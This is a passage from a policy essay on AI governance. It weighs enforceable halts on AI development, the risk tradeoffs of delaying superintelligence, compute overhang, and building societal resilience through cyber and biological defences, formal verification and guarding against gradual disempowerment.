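Governments that inspect data centres, interview scientists and control the supply of chips could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues reply that the current course is worse, because whoever controls the first aligned superintelligence might gain unrivalled power. They think that could be as few as one to ten people. They propose narrow legal powers, international oversight and openness about how officials use their powers.

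Their reply is persuasive about chips, since inspecting a warehouse of processors intrudes very little on most people's lives. It is less persuasive about research, where Carlsmith thinks the surveillance needed to rule out secret work on algorithms would quickly become "extremely scary in itself". If algorithms improved until home computers could train dangerous models, enforcing even a limit on compute would require governments to watch everyone. Scher and colleagues call such surveillance morally undesirable and use this as an argument for restricting research early, while only thousands of people are involved.

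Carlsmith is more worried about who would decide what happens next. An American regulator can approve aircraft without building any, but no neutral body has similar authority over the United States and China. An international body might end up controlling AI development itself, or one country might use military superiority to impose the rules on everyone else.

Carlsmith also shares Amodei's fear that a halt could hand the lead to authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues admit that even a fair agreement would probably end the United States' lead. Astral Codex Ten gives this as a reason why China might accept Plan A, because a country losing a race should welcome an enforced tie. The United States might refuse for the same reason.

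### How would it end?

Scher and colleagues propose lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work. But either the United States or China could block this. A country that was gaining ground in other ways might find reasons to prolong the halt, and one that lost patience could resume development only by breaking the agreement.

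Carlsmith sees another problem with letting development resume step by step. A company that wanted to build a new model would have to show that it was safe, which could mean revealing how it worked. An American company would expect its secrets to reach China through the international inspectors, and perhaps then to reach a hidden Chinese project. The countries could instead share everything, as Plan A proposes, or approve no new models. Carlsmith thinks national security officials would find sharing everything very hard to accept, and that a halt with no way to approve safe progress would be harder to agree on and sustain.

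If a halt collapsed, AI might advance faster than if there had never been one. Suppose chip makers increased the world's computing capacity by only half each year during a five-year halt. Developers would then have about 7.6 times as much computing power as when the halt began, and could make in months progress that would otherwise have taken years. Partly for this reason, the draft treaty allows the Council to cap chip production. A cap would also slow down anyone who broke the halt, but it would hold back ordinary uses of AI too.

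A successful halt would have downsides too. About 0.75% of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1%. If safe superintelligence could end both dangers, each year of waiting would have to reduce the risk from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point to be worthwhile, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks the first few years would easily pass this test. The test becomes harder to pass as researchers solve the easier problems, so he objects to demands for near-certainty before a halt can end. Waiting would do more harm if the world became more dangerous during the halt, perhaps because existing AI made it easier to create a pandemic.

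### Which limits could governments check?

These arguments suggest very different prospects for different kinds of limit. The durations below are rough judgements, and assume that AI doesn't suddenly make research much faster:

| Limit | Countries that must take part | How well they could check it | How long it might hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply of new AI chips | The United States, China and a few chip-making countries | Well | A decade or more, unless new suppliers appear |
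| Training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP | The same, plus any other country with large data centres | Fairly well, with inspectors on site | A few years, longer if governments lower the limit |
| Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP | Almost every country | Poorly for small clusters | A few years at most |
| Use of existing AI for AI research | Almost every country | Poorly until monitoring improves | Unknown |
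| Research on algorithms | Every country with capable researchers | Fairly well at home, poorly between rivals | Unknown |

The United States and China could start with the first two limits, but they would soon need to extend the rules to other countries. Scher and colleagues think that if only those two halted, the next country might reach the level of today's most advanced AI within a couple of years. The few countries that make chips and chip-making machines could delay that considerably by refusing to supply anyone outside the agreement.

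So Amodei is right that governments couldn't enforce a complete and permanent halt with the tools they have now. This objection is much weaker against the intermediate steps among his four levels of agreement, such as capping the largest training runs for a few years. Governments could also develop the missing tools before they agree to use them. IFP, an American think tank, recommended in 2026 that the United States prepare verification measures with China through their AI dialogue. That would commit neither country to a halt, but it could shorten the one to five years they might otherwise wait for equipment after deciding to halt.

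## What is gained by delaying something that cannot be prevented?

A halt that governments could enforce for only a few years could still be worthwhile, even though somebody would probably build superintelligence in the end. Similarly, a patient who is certain to need a dangerous operation has reason to care whether it happens this month or in three years, when the surgeon has had more practice. The right date depends on how fast the surgeon improves and how fast the patient gets worse.

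### State risk and step risk

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of risk that match the patient's two worries. A *state risk* comes from staying in a dangerous situation, so it grows with time. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A *step risk*, which the philosopher Toby Ord calls a transition risk, comes from moving to a new situation. People face it once, at the transition, however long they have waited.

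Launching the first superintelligence carries a step risk, which is the danger of the transition itself. Delaying the launch prolongs people's exposure to state risks, which build up over time, from nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and the AI that already exists. A safe superintelligence might remove those state risks. Delay therefore makes people safer only if it reduces the step risk by more than it adds in state risk.

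Delay does not always reduce risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) considers a world in which the danger depends only on how advanced technology is. In that world, slowing down keeps people in the dangerous stage for longer and makes a catastrophe more likely. The case for delay therefore depends on something improving in the meantime.

### How long is it worth waiting?

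In a simple model, somebody will certainly launch superintelligence one day, and people can choose only the date. Launching today would cause a catastrophe with probability p. Safety research reduces that risk at a rate r, so after t years it is p·e^(−rt). Each year of waiting also adds a probability h of some other catastrophe. The total risk is therefore about ht + p·e^(−rt).

Waiting a little longer is worthwhile while the step risk is falling faster than h. The two balance when p·r·e^(−rt) = h, so the best delay is

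t = ln(p·r/h)/r

If p·r is below h, then from the first day waiting adds more risk than it removes, so the best delay is zero. The table shows the total risk when p is 20%. All these numbers are invented, and adding the two risks slightly overstates the larger totals.

| Years of delay | r = 0.2, h = 0.2% | r = 0.2, h = 1% | r = 0.02, h = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 16.6% | 17.4% | 20.6% |
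| 2 | 13.8% | 15.4% | 21.2% |
| 5 | 8.4% | 12.4% | 23% |
| 7 | 6.3% | 11.9% | 24% |
| 15 | 4% | 16% | 30% |
| **Best delay** | About 15 years | About 7 years | None |

In the first case, the best delay cuts the total risk from 20% to about 4%, and the waiting itself accounts for three of the remaining four percentage points. But nearly three-quarters of the reduction comes from the first five years. A delay of only two years would still remove about six percentage points of risk, even if superintelligence were certain to follow.

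In the last case, the same delay does harm. The second and third columns differ only in r, which measures how well people use the time. A halt during which companies laid off their alignment researchers would look the same from outside as a productive one.

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify this difference. He models the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly everything. His main figures come from the AI Futures Project, which guesses that at full speed this period would last 18 months and carry a 75% risk of losing control of AI. In his model, a company that pauses and uses all its chips to serve customers learns about safety at half its usual speed. If it moves its research chips to safety instead, it learns at more than twice the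 usual speed. If safety research achieves nothing, slowing development so that the period lasts a year longer raises the risk by five percentage points. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, so these figures show little beyond what the AI Futures Project's guesses imply.

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) solves a model much like the one above. It finds that if h never falls to zero, humanity should eventually launch, however dangerous the launch, because waiting forever is certain to end badly. The best time to launch is when the step risk has fallen to h/(r + h), which is about 1% if safety research removes 10% of the risk each year and other dangers add 0.1%. A government that fears for its own survival will use a higher h. If it puts its yearly risk at 1%, it will launch when the step risk is about 9%, long before the rest of humanity would want it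 to.

### Whose losses count?

The value of h also depends on whether ordinary deaths count against waiting. Bostrom (2026) says in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that they do, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal illness. He considers only the interests of people alive today, about 170,000 of whom die every day. He assumes the average person has 40 years left to live, and that a superintelligence that went well would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

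If people had to choose between launching now and never launching, these assumptions would favour launching at any risk of human extinction below 97%. That threshold depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years, and would fall to 33% if superintelligence added only 20 years to each life.

When Bostrom lets people choose the date, the results are much less extreme. His simplest timing model has the same form as the one above, with ordinary deaths setting the cost of waiting. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these best delays:

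| Share of remaining risk that safety research removes each year | 5% risk today | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because researchers soon finish. It also depends on how much people value the distant future. With a 50% risk and 1% yearly progress, the best delay is zero. If people care 3% less about each successive year, the best delay is 29 years, because centuries of extra life then count for less. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good as life now, the best delay is zero again.

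Bostrom's simple model probably overstates the harm of short delays. It treats 40 years of remaining life as a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, but only about 0.75% of people die each year, because most are still fairly young. If the risk of an AI catastrophe starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year, the best delay in the model is about three years. Using the actual death rate would extend that to eight or nine years, or slightly less because the population is aging.

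Critics object more to what Bostrom leaves out. The mathematician Häggström, who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his view of AI, objects in *Full speed ahead!* that most people also care about future generations, and that Bostrom never asks whether the world's population would consent to the gamble. In the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Kulveit complained similarly that the analysis ignores whether the people facing the risk want to take it. Another commenter noted that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies, and that he wouldn't endorse that view all things considered.

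Bostrom's earlier work instead took a longtermist view, which gives great weight to everyone who might live in the future. Extinction would prevent all of those people from existing. In 2003 he calculated that, on this view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. Ordinary deaths during the delay then hardly matter, and h shrinks to the yearly chance that something else destroys humanity first.

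These views differ greatly on long delays but often agree on short ones. With p and r both at 20%, the first year of waiting removes 3.6 percentage points of step risk, which exceeds the loss from waiting that year even at Bostrom's 2.5%. So someone who cares only about people alive today can still favour a delay of a few years, provided safety research is making good progress.

### The jump when a halt ends

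Chip makers and researchers may keep working during a halt. When it ends, developers could use the chips and research that have accumulated to advance very suddenly. This is the *overhang* objection, and it has two parts.

In the earlier example, the jump after a five-year halt would cancel only part of the delay. The halt left developers with 7.6 times as much computing power. If effective compute had been growing fifteenfold a year before the halt, that increase is worth about nine months of progress. If algorithms also kept getting three times as efficient each year, the two together would be worth about two years and nine months. Even if developers could use all of it on the first day, the halt would still have delayed AI by more than two years.

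A harder objection to answer is that when a halt ends, nearly three years of progress might arrive within weeks, leaving no time to study the systems in between or get used to living with them. Bostrom also describes an extreme case in which a halt lasts until people can run superintelligence on ordinary home computers and nobody can govern it any more.

Gan finds that a jump after a pause can sometimes make things safer. In his scenario, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk of catastrophe by almost five percentage points even if nobody learns anything, because the company resumes with more compute and spends less time with the dangerous later models. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. But he assumes that moving twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If haste also makes each step more dangerous, as people who worry about an overhang think, his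 result could reverse.

A better reply is that developers don't have to use the extra compute to go faster. In Gan's scenario, compute quadruples in a year, so a company that starts a year late can follow its original schedule with an eighth of its compute instead of half, and use the rest for safety. If it spends the first year on safety research alone and then does this, the risk falls from 75% to about 2%, or to 8% if safety research is almost a third less productive than Gan assumes. Customers would get no service for 30 months, so no company would do this voluntarily. Less disruptive versions leave more risk. Every version needs somebody to keep limiting the pace after the halt ends, so a gradual exit is much safer than a deadline after which all limits end.

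### The rival who doesn't wait

A delay can also let a less careful developer launch first. Suppose the leader's launch would carry a 20% risk and the rival's 40%. If r is 0.2 and h is 0.2%, waiting a year lowers the leader's risk to about 16%. The wait is still worthwhile if it adds less than about a 15% chance that the rival launches first. If the leader publishes its safety research and the rival uses it, the rival's risk falls too, to about 33%, and the 15% limit rises to about 21%.

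So the objection is a good reason to limit a delay that one side makes alone. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at four to eight months, and thinks the closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. The leader might then lose only part of its advantage by delaying a few months. Bostrom rather likes this kind of pause, because it needs no new authority to enforce it and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. Companies that are only weeks or months apart, though, have little lead to give up.

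A longer delay requires the rival to wait too. Governments would have to check that it did, which they could probably do for a few years. The objection would then apply only to developers outside the agreement and to secret projects, which would start with much less compute.

### Early or late?

Some safety researchers say they can't learn much by waiting, because they need the most advanced models to study. Amodei used this argument against the pause proposed in 2023. Bostrom uses it to argue for pausing late, once a system capable of superintelligence exists but is not yet in wide use, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers can then test the system directly and use it to help with their work. He expects weeks or months of very rapid progress on safety, then about a year of fast progress, and then diminishing returns. In some of his scenarios, it is even worth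 speeding up development beforehand to reach this period sooner.

But during a halt to new models, researchers could keep studying the strongest existing ones, and they are unlikely to have learned everything they can from a model within months of its release. The objection is much stronger against a halt of several decades.

An early pause also has two advantages. The models are weaker, so waiting is less dangerous, and anything researchers learn can protect every later model. Gan compares these advantages with Bostrom's. In his scenario, a company pauses for 12 months, moves its research chips to safety and then resumes its old schedule:

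| Assumption about safety research | Best month to start | Risk if the pause starts then | Risk if it starts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive throughout | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as productive by the end | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Half of early knowledge becomes useless | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Both of the last two | 9 | 27% | 30% |

With no pause, the risk is 75% in every row. Pausing at all lowers it by at least 44 percentage points, and choosing the best month lowers it by at most three more. Gan measures time from the point when AI can do all of software engineering, so these results don't show that a pause in 2023 would have done much good. They do suggest that a company at that stage shouldn't wait for the best moment to pause.

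A government that planned to step in at the last minute could easily miss its chance, because it would have only a few weeks to recognise that the time had come. In Gan's scenario, AI speeds up its own development, so the second half of the advance takes only the last three months, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those months. By about month 17, even a pause devoted to safety does more harm than good, because the company is already running a very dangerous model during the pause.

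Bostrom warns that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help. Under Plan A, the long pause also comes late. It lasts much longer than the few months Bostrom often recommends because, according to a summary by Luisa Rodriguez and Elizabeth Cox, the plan assumes alignment is probably solvable, "but not in three months".

Carlsmith suggests preparing for a pause without deciding when it should happen, which he calls "building the brakes". Governments and companies would develop the ability to stop now and use it if they got stronger evidence that they had to. He expects AI systems to do much of the alignment research eventually, but points out that they will need time for it too. Preparing early makes a late pause possible, and sacrifices much less than an early pause that turns out to be unnecessary.

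### Speeding up protection

Differential technological development, which Drago illustrated with renewable energy, goes back to Bostrom's 2002 proposal to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* includes this among the "robustly positive actions" that humanity should take.

The delay model shows why speeding up safety research appeals to people who think they can't change when superintelligence arrives. The step risk depends on the speed of safety research, r, multiplied by the time until superintelligence, t, so doubling r reduces the risk as much as doubling t. If p is 20%, r is 0.1 and superintelligence is five years away, the step risk at launch is about 12%. Raising r to 0.2 lowers it to about 7%, as would waiting five more years with r at 0.1.

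But doubling r is difficult. Gan assumes that giving safety research twenty times its usual share of compute makes it less than three times as fast, because some of the work depends on things other than chips. If that is roughly right, money can substitute for only part of the time a delay would provide, and even a fast safety programme would still benefit from one.

It can also be hard to tell which technologies are protective. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It made chatbots better behaved and also much easier to sell. Binder also raises the worry that publishing a safety technique could lower the risk just enough for a frightened government to launch. In his model, however, that government would have launched within a few years anyway, at a slightly higher risk. The technique does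 harm only if something would have changed the government's mind in the meantime, such as the end of a war scare. By contrast, Fudenberg and Koh find that better safety research makes racing less tempting.

Other protective technologies lower h, the harm from waiting. Better defences against pandemics and cyberattacks would make the years before superintelligence less dangerous. Treatments for ageing would too, if we count ordinary deaths as Bostrom does. He considers a case in which people become confident that medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. They would then face less risk of death over fifty years of waiting than they now face over ten, and he thinks it might make sense to wait that long. Medical researchers may be able to achieve this with specialised AI that is far short of superintelligence.

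## Which harms can a society withstand, and which can it not?

Resilience appeals to people who think nobody can stop AI development, because it works without controlling what anyone builds. A hospital with paper records and its own generator can get through a cyberattack without any agreement between the United States and China.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, distinguish measures that change AI systems, or limit who gets them, from adaptation, which takes the systems as given and changes the society around them. In their account, harm develops in stages. Somebody builds a capability, it spreads, somebody uses it dangerously, and that use causes initial harm, which then has wider consequences. Adaptation can interrupt the last three stages, through what they call avoidance, defence and remedy.

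Suppose terrorists want to use AI to attack a power grid. Governments can deter some of them by agreeing to prosecute hackers across borders (avoidance). Grid operators can find and fix security flaws in their software so that an attack fails (defence). If an attack succeeds anyway, backup generators can keep hospitals open while engineers restart the grid using a plan they have practised (remedy).

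Bernardi and colleagues argue for adaptation because AI gets harder to control as it gets cheaper to build. Some developers will leave safeguards off, and others will fail to protect their models. Meta's Llama, for example, leaked a week after Meta began sharing it with researchers. Bernardi and colleagues still want companies to build safeguards, and see adaptation as a complement to them. How much adaptation can achieve is uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls current resilience efforts "uneven and largely untested".

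### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that a permanent ban on a dangerous AI capability, such as helping a novice engineer smallpox, would have to cover more people each year as the capability gets cheaper. A policy aimed at the frontier has to cover only the biggest developers. Toner compares the ban to controlling nuclear weapons if a bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but they would end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

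She recommends making the most of the adaptation buffer instead. Suppose a capability becomes widely available L months after it first appears at the frontier, and defences against it take D months. If defenders start when the capability appears, society is exposed for D − L months, or not at all if D is smaller than L. Open-weight models have recently lagged by about three to ten months. The defence times in this table are invented:

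| Defence | Months needed | Months exposed if L = 4 | If L = 8 | If L = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A browser maker fixes its code and updates every user | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Volunteers repair a widely used software library | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Hospitals replace their old equipment | 36 | 32 | 28 | 16 |

Delaying the spread by a year, from 8 months to 20, makes no difference to the browser. It closes the gap for the library and shortens the hospitals' exposure by a year, to 16 months.

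Toner also wants better forecasts of dangerous capabilities. If defenders start work F months before the capability appears, the exposure falls to D − L − F. A year's warning then shortens the exposure as much as a year's delay would, and no company has to hold back a product. But it is hard to persuade a hospital to spend money on a threat that nobody has seen yet.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, concentrates on reducing D. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023) he proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc, a form of differential technological development that favours defences which don't need a central authority, such as secure software and cleaner indoor air. He thinks people stay free more easily in places that are easy to defend, such as mountainous Switzerland. In a follow-up in January 2025, he also suggested that if the world needed something stronger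 than defence, it should be able to cut available compute by 90 to 99% for a year or two.

The buffer calculation also assumes that defenders face one threat at a time. If the same people need 12 months to deal with each new capability and a new one appears every six months, after three years they will have dealt with three of the six capabilities and will be falling further behind. Toner says that if several threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil, she doesn't "particularly like our chances".

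### How much nonproliferation?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further than Toner and want policymakers to reject nonproliferation, the attempt to keep models in a few hands. They expect AI to spread through society gradually, as electricity did. They argue that nonproliferation can fail all at once if somebody steals a model's weights or finds a cheaper way to train one. They also argue that it leaves many products dependent on the same few models, so that one flaw affects all of them, and compare this with the worms that spread through Windows computers in the 2000s.

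Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a model can recognise misuse. A criminal might ask it to summarise somebody's public profiles and then write that person a persuasive email. Each request is innocent by itself, and the model cannot detect that the email will carry a link to a fake bank. So they would put the main defences where the attack arrives, with email filters, browsers that block fake websites, and training for staff.

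Narayanan and Kapoor point out in a 2026 follow-up, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, that automated tools have for years been much better than people at finding software flaws. Anyone could download these tools for free, and defenders made good use of them because they had deeper access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that earlier transitions were painful, and that 15-year-olds could at one time take down leading shopping sites.

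Kapoor and Narayanan's practical disagreement with Toner is fairly small. She supports holding dangerous capabilities back for a year or two while defenders prepare. By 2026 they had accepted that testing models before release could give defenders more time, and that restricting access might help in the short run. None of the three expects restrictions on a given level of capability to last.

It is less clear that anyone will use the time well. Kapoor and Narayanan think governments neglect resilience because it requires legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president can restrict a few companies with one order. Schools, hospitals and small local governments are among the hardest to protect, because they have few security staff. A serious weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's proposal is that it depends on governments becoming more competent, which may take longer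 than the buffer allows.

### Letting defenders go first

Software security has provided the first large test. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, which had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Willison (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that Anthropic gave the model to a small group of partners, instead of releasing it to the public, so that the software industry could prepare.

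By 22 May, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. Several partners said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

Fixing them was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the maintainers of open-source software, who are often volunteers, and the maintainers had fixed 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send fewer reports. Companies repairing their own code were faster, fixing over 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker, publicly available Claude model.

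The backlog was far larger by November. The security company VulnCheck, in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings since September but just 15 fixes. The German site KIberblick, in *Glasswing* (2026), disputes part of VulnCheck's reading of these figures. The record covers only open-source software, so it omits any flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fixed in their own products. Most of the open-source findings were also still unconfirmed in May. The 217 fixes therefore understate the project's achievements, but they suggest that finding flaws is no longer the main difficulty.

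The experience of a programmer who goes by pancake shows why. As a hobby, he maintains radare2, a tool for analysing programs that has over a million lines of code. In *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026), he describes receiving 372 reports from Anthropic's scanner in one email. He found no false alarms among them. His policy is to fix known flaws within 24 hours, but fixing one a day would take him just over a year. Anthropic's scanner found these flaws after he had fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found earlier in the year.

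Even after a fix is written, users remain exposed until they install it. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports the programmer Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack. A published fix is one such clue, and GLM 5.3 built attacks on Firefox from the browser's security patches. D therefore has to include the time until the slowest important user updates, which could be years for a hospital with old machines.

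Meanwhile, the buffer was shrinking. Seven months after Glasswing began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the published model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained on everything. Removing the material doubled the model's failures, but it still did far better than its predecessor, which had solved 33.3%. By Moonshot's count, a rival open model from DeepSeek solved 85.7%, so an attacker could use that one instead. Moonshot says the best closed models are still ahead, which leaves defenders some advantage.

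Moonshot's choice also involves a trade-off that Narayanan and Kapoor warn about. A model that is worse at exploiting flaws may also be worse at helping volunteers check which flaws are dangerous, and volunteers are the most likely to depend on a free model.

### Proofs instead of patches

Patching might never catch up if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed. A mathematical proof that a program lacks a certain kind of flaw could end the search for flaws of that kind, because even a more capable attacker can't find a flaw that doesn't exist. Such proofs used to take experts years, which made them impractical for most software.

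In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Programmers already test such libraries by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Claude had to prove that no input of up to 64 megabytes could make the test programs crash from a memory error. The Russian site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude also found and fixed hundreds of errors that random testing had missed.

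These proofs apply only to code compiled for RISC-V chips, while most phones and servers use other kinds. A proof also rules out only what somebody thought to specify, so a program can be free of memory errors and still let the wrong person log in. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the method but notes that systems with formal proofs still have bugs. Even so, these proofs are the best evidence so far that AI can give defenders a lasting advantage, at least in software that somebody verifies.

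### Biology takes longer

Human bodies can't be updated remotely the way software can. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Moderna gave its mRNA vaccine to a first volunteer in March, but regulators didn't authorise the first mRNA vaccines until December. Most of that time went on trials and manufacturing, so an AI that designed vaccines instantly would have saved little of it.

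Software makers can start patching as soon as a model learns to find flaws, but scientists can't make a vaccine against a particular new virus until they know what it is, which may be only after the attack. The defences worth building during the buffer are therefore the ones that work against many diseases. Toner's examples include a universal flu vaccine, antiviral drugs that work on many viruses, stockpiles of protective equipment, and monitoring that spots outbreaks early.

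Screening DNA orders is among the faster options. Companies that make DNA can check each sequence against a list of dangerous ones and ask who the customer is. Kapoor and Narayanan stress that an attacker also needs materials, specialised equipment and laboratory skill, so there are several places to intervene. But an attacker can order from the least careful supplier, and an unfamiliar sequence may get past the list.

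Cleaner indoor air would help against germs that nobody has seen before, because filters, ventilation and germicidal lamps work regardless of a virus's genome. Like proofs, they are hard for an attacker to get around with a cleverer design. But installing them in a country's schools, offices and trains would take many years.

When Toner wrote, she thought the buffer for one biological capability had already begun. In February 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. If open-weight models were at most ten months behind OpenAI's, that buffer had run out by early 2026. Practical obstacles in the laboratory may still be protecting people, but better models could help novices overcome some of them.

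### What a society can recover from

Software and biology suggest three things to ask about other dangers: whether there is warning, whether defence can improve as fast as the threat, and whether people can recover if defence fails. The answers in the table are rough judgements:

| Harm | Warning | Can defence keep up? | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cyberattacks** | Months | In well-run organisations | Usually |
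| **Engineered pandemics** | Months for the capability, perhaps none for the attack | Slowly | Partial, after many deaths |
| **Accidents** | Usually, from smaller accidents | Mostly, with regulation | Usually |
| **Job loss** | Months or years | Depends on taxes and benefits | Possible while governments can pay |
| **Gradual loss of human influence** | Years, but no clear alarm | Weakly, because competition rewards giving way | Harder the longer it continues |
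| **Loss of control to a superintelligence** | Perhaps, from weaker systems | Probably not | Probably none |

Accidents are the most familiar kind of harm. Narayanan and Kapoor compare self-driving car companies. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while Cruise lost its licence and closed. People could see who had caused a crash, so carelessness hurt the company responsible. They admit that social media turned out worse, because it is very hard to show that a particular product caused a particular harm. AI will probably cause some accidents that are easy to trace to a product and others that are not.

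An accident is much harder to absorb when it happens everywhere at once. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. Most affected organisations recovered within days because staff could restart the machines by hand. Recovery would be harder if an AI system failed after thousands of organisations had come to rely on it and let go of the people who used to do its work. Spare capacity and a variety of suppliers are good protection against such failures, but both look wasteful when everything is working.

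Job loss usually comes with more warning. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that companies need time to build products and reorganise work around AI, which slows its effect on employment. American employers already lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month, and most find other work. Governments also know how to pay benefits and retrain people. Bernardi and colleagues note that compensation could exceed lost wages.

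That assumes there are other jobs, or at least a government willing to pay. Bernardi and colleagues warn that sudden mass unemployment could cause political instability, which would be much harder to repair than the early stages of automation. A country that waited for proof of mass unemployment before reforming its taxes and benefits might act too late.

### When one failure is enough

Most defences against misuse can fail sometimes without disaster. A bank that stops 99% of frauds can pay for the rest. Bostrom's essay *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) considers technologies for which even rare failures could be disastrous. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but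 Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and an electric current.

His hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless the world becomes much better at policing individuals and governing states. He doesn't claim to know that this is true, but he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

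As more people gain access to a weapon, defences against it have to improve just to keep the risk from rising. Suppose a million people could use some weapon, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of trying in a given year. The chance that somebody tries is then about 63%, and a defence that stops 99% of attempts reduces the chance of a successful attack to about 1% a year. If a hundred million people could use the weapon, there would be about a hundred attempts a year, and the same defence would leave a 63% chance of at least one success. If a single success could kill millions, there may be no time to learn from it.

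Bostrom's remedies include slowing dangerous technologies, speeding up protective ones and, in the extreme case, watching everyone all the time. Toner, Narayanan and Kapoor object strongly to anything like that surveillance. They can fairly reply that nobody has shown AI to be a black ball. Someone with a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon is still far from having one, and defenders have a chance to intervene at each remaining step. But this reply holds only while those steps stay difficult. If one becomes easy, the case for holding back that particular capability gets much stronger.

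### Losing influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a danger that involves no attacker. They argue that economies, cultures and governments have served people reasonably well partly because they needed people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials who will carry out orders. If AI can do all this more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will lose much of their power to bargain, strike or refuse.

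Income and payroll taxes provide more than four-fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that is paid by people who work. A government that got its money from a few AI companies instead would have less reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and content. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries funded by oil, where rulers often depend little on their citizens.

Everyone could watch it happen, so there would be plenty of warning, but each step might look sensible. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers saves money, and a ministry that lets AI draft its rules works faster. Those who insist on slower human decisions lose customers or elections. The changes also reinforce each other, since companies that no longer need workers can use their wealth to influence the laws that might have protected those workers.

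Bernardi and colleagues consider a similar danger and suggest that governments could forbid automated decisions in some high-stakes roles, require human oversight in others, and remove harmful AI decision-makers much as competition authorities break up monopolies. All of these measures are worth taking early. They would work less well later because they require a government that still answers to its citizens, and the danger is that the government will stop answering to them.

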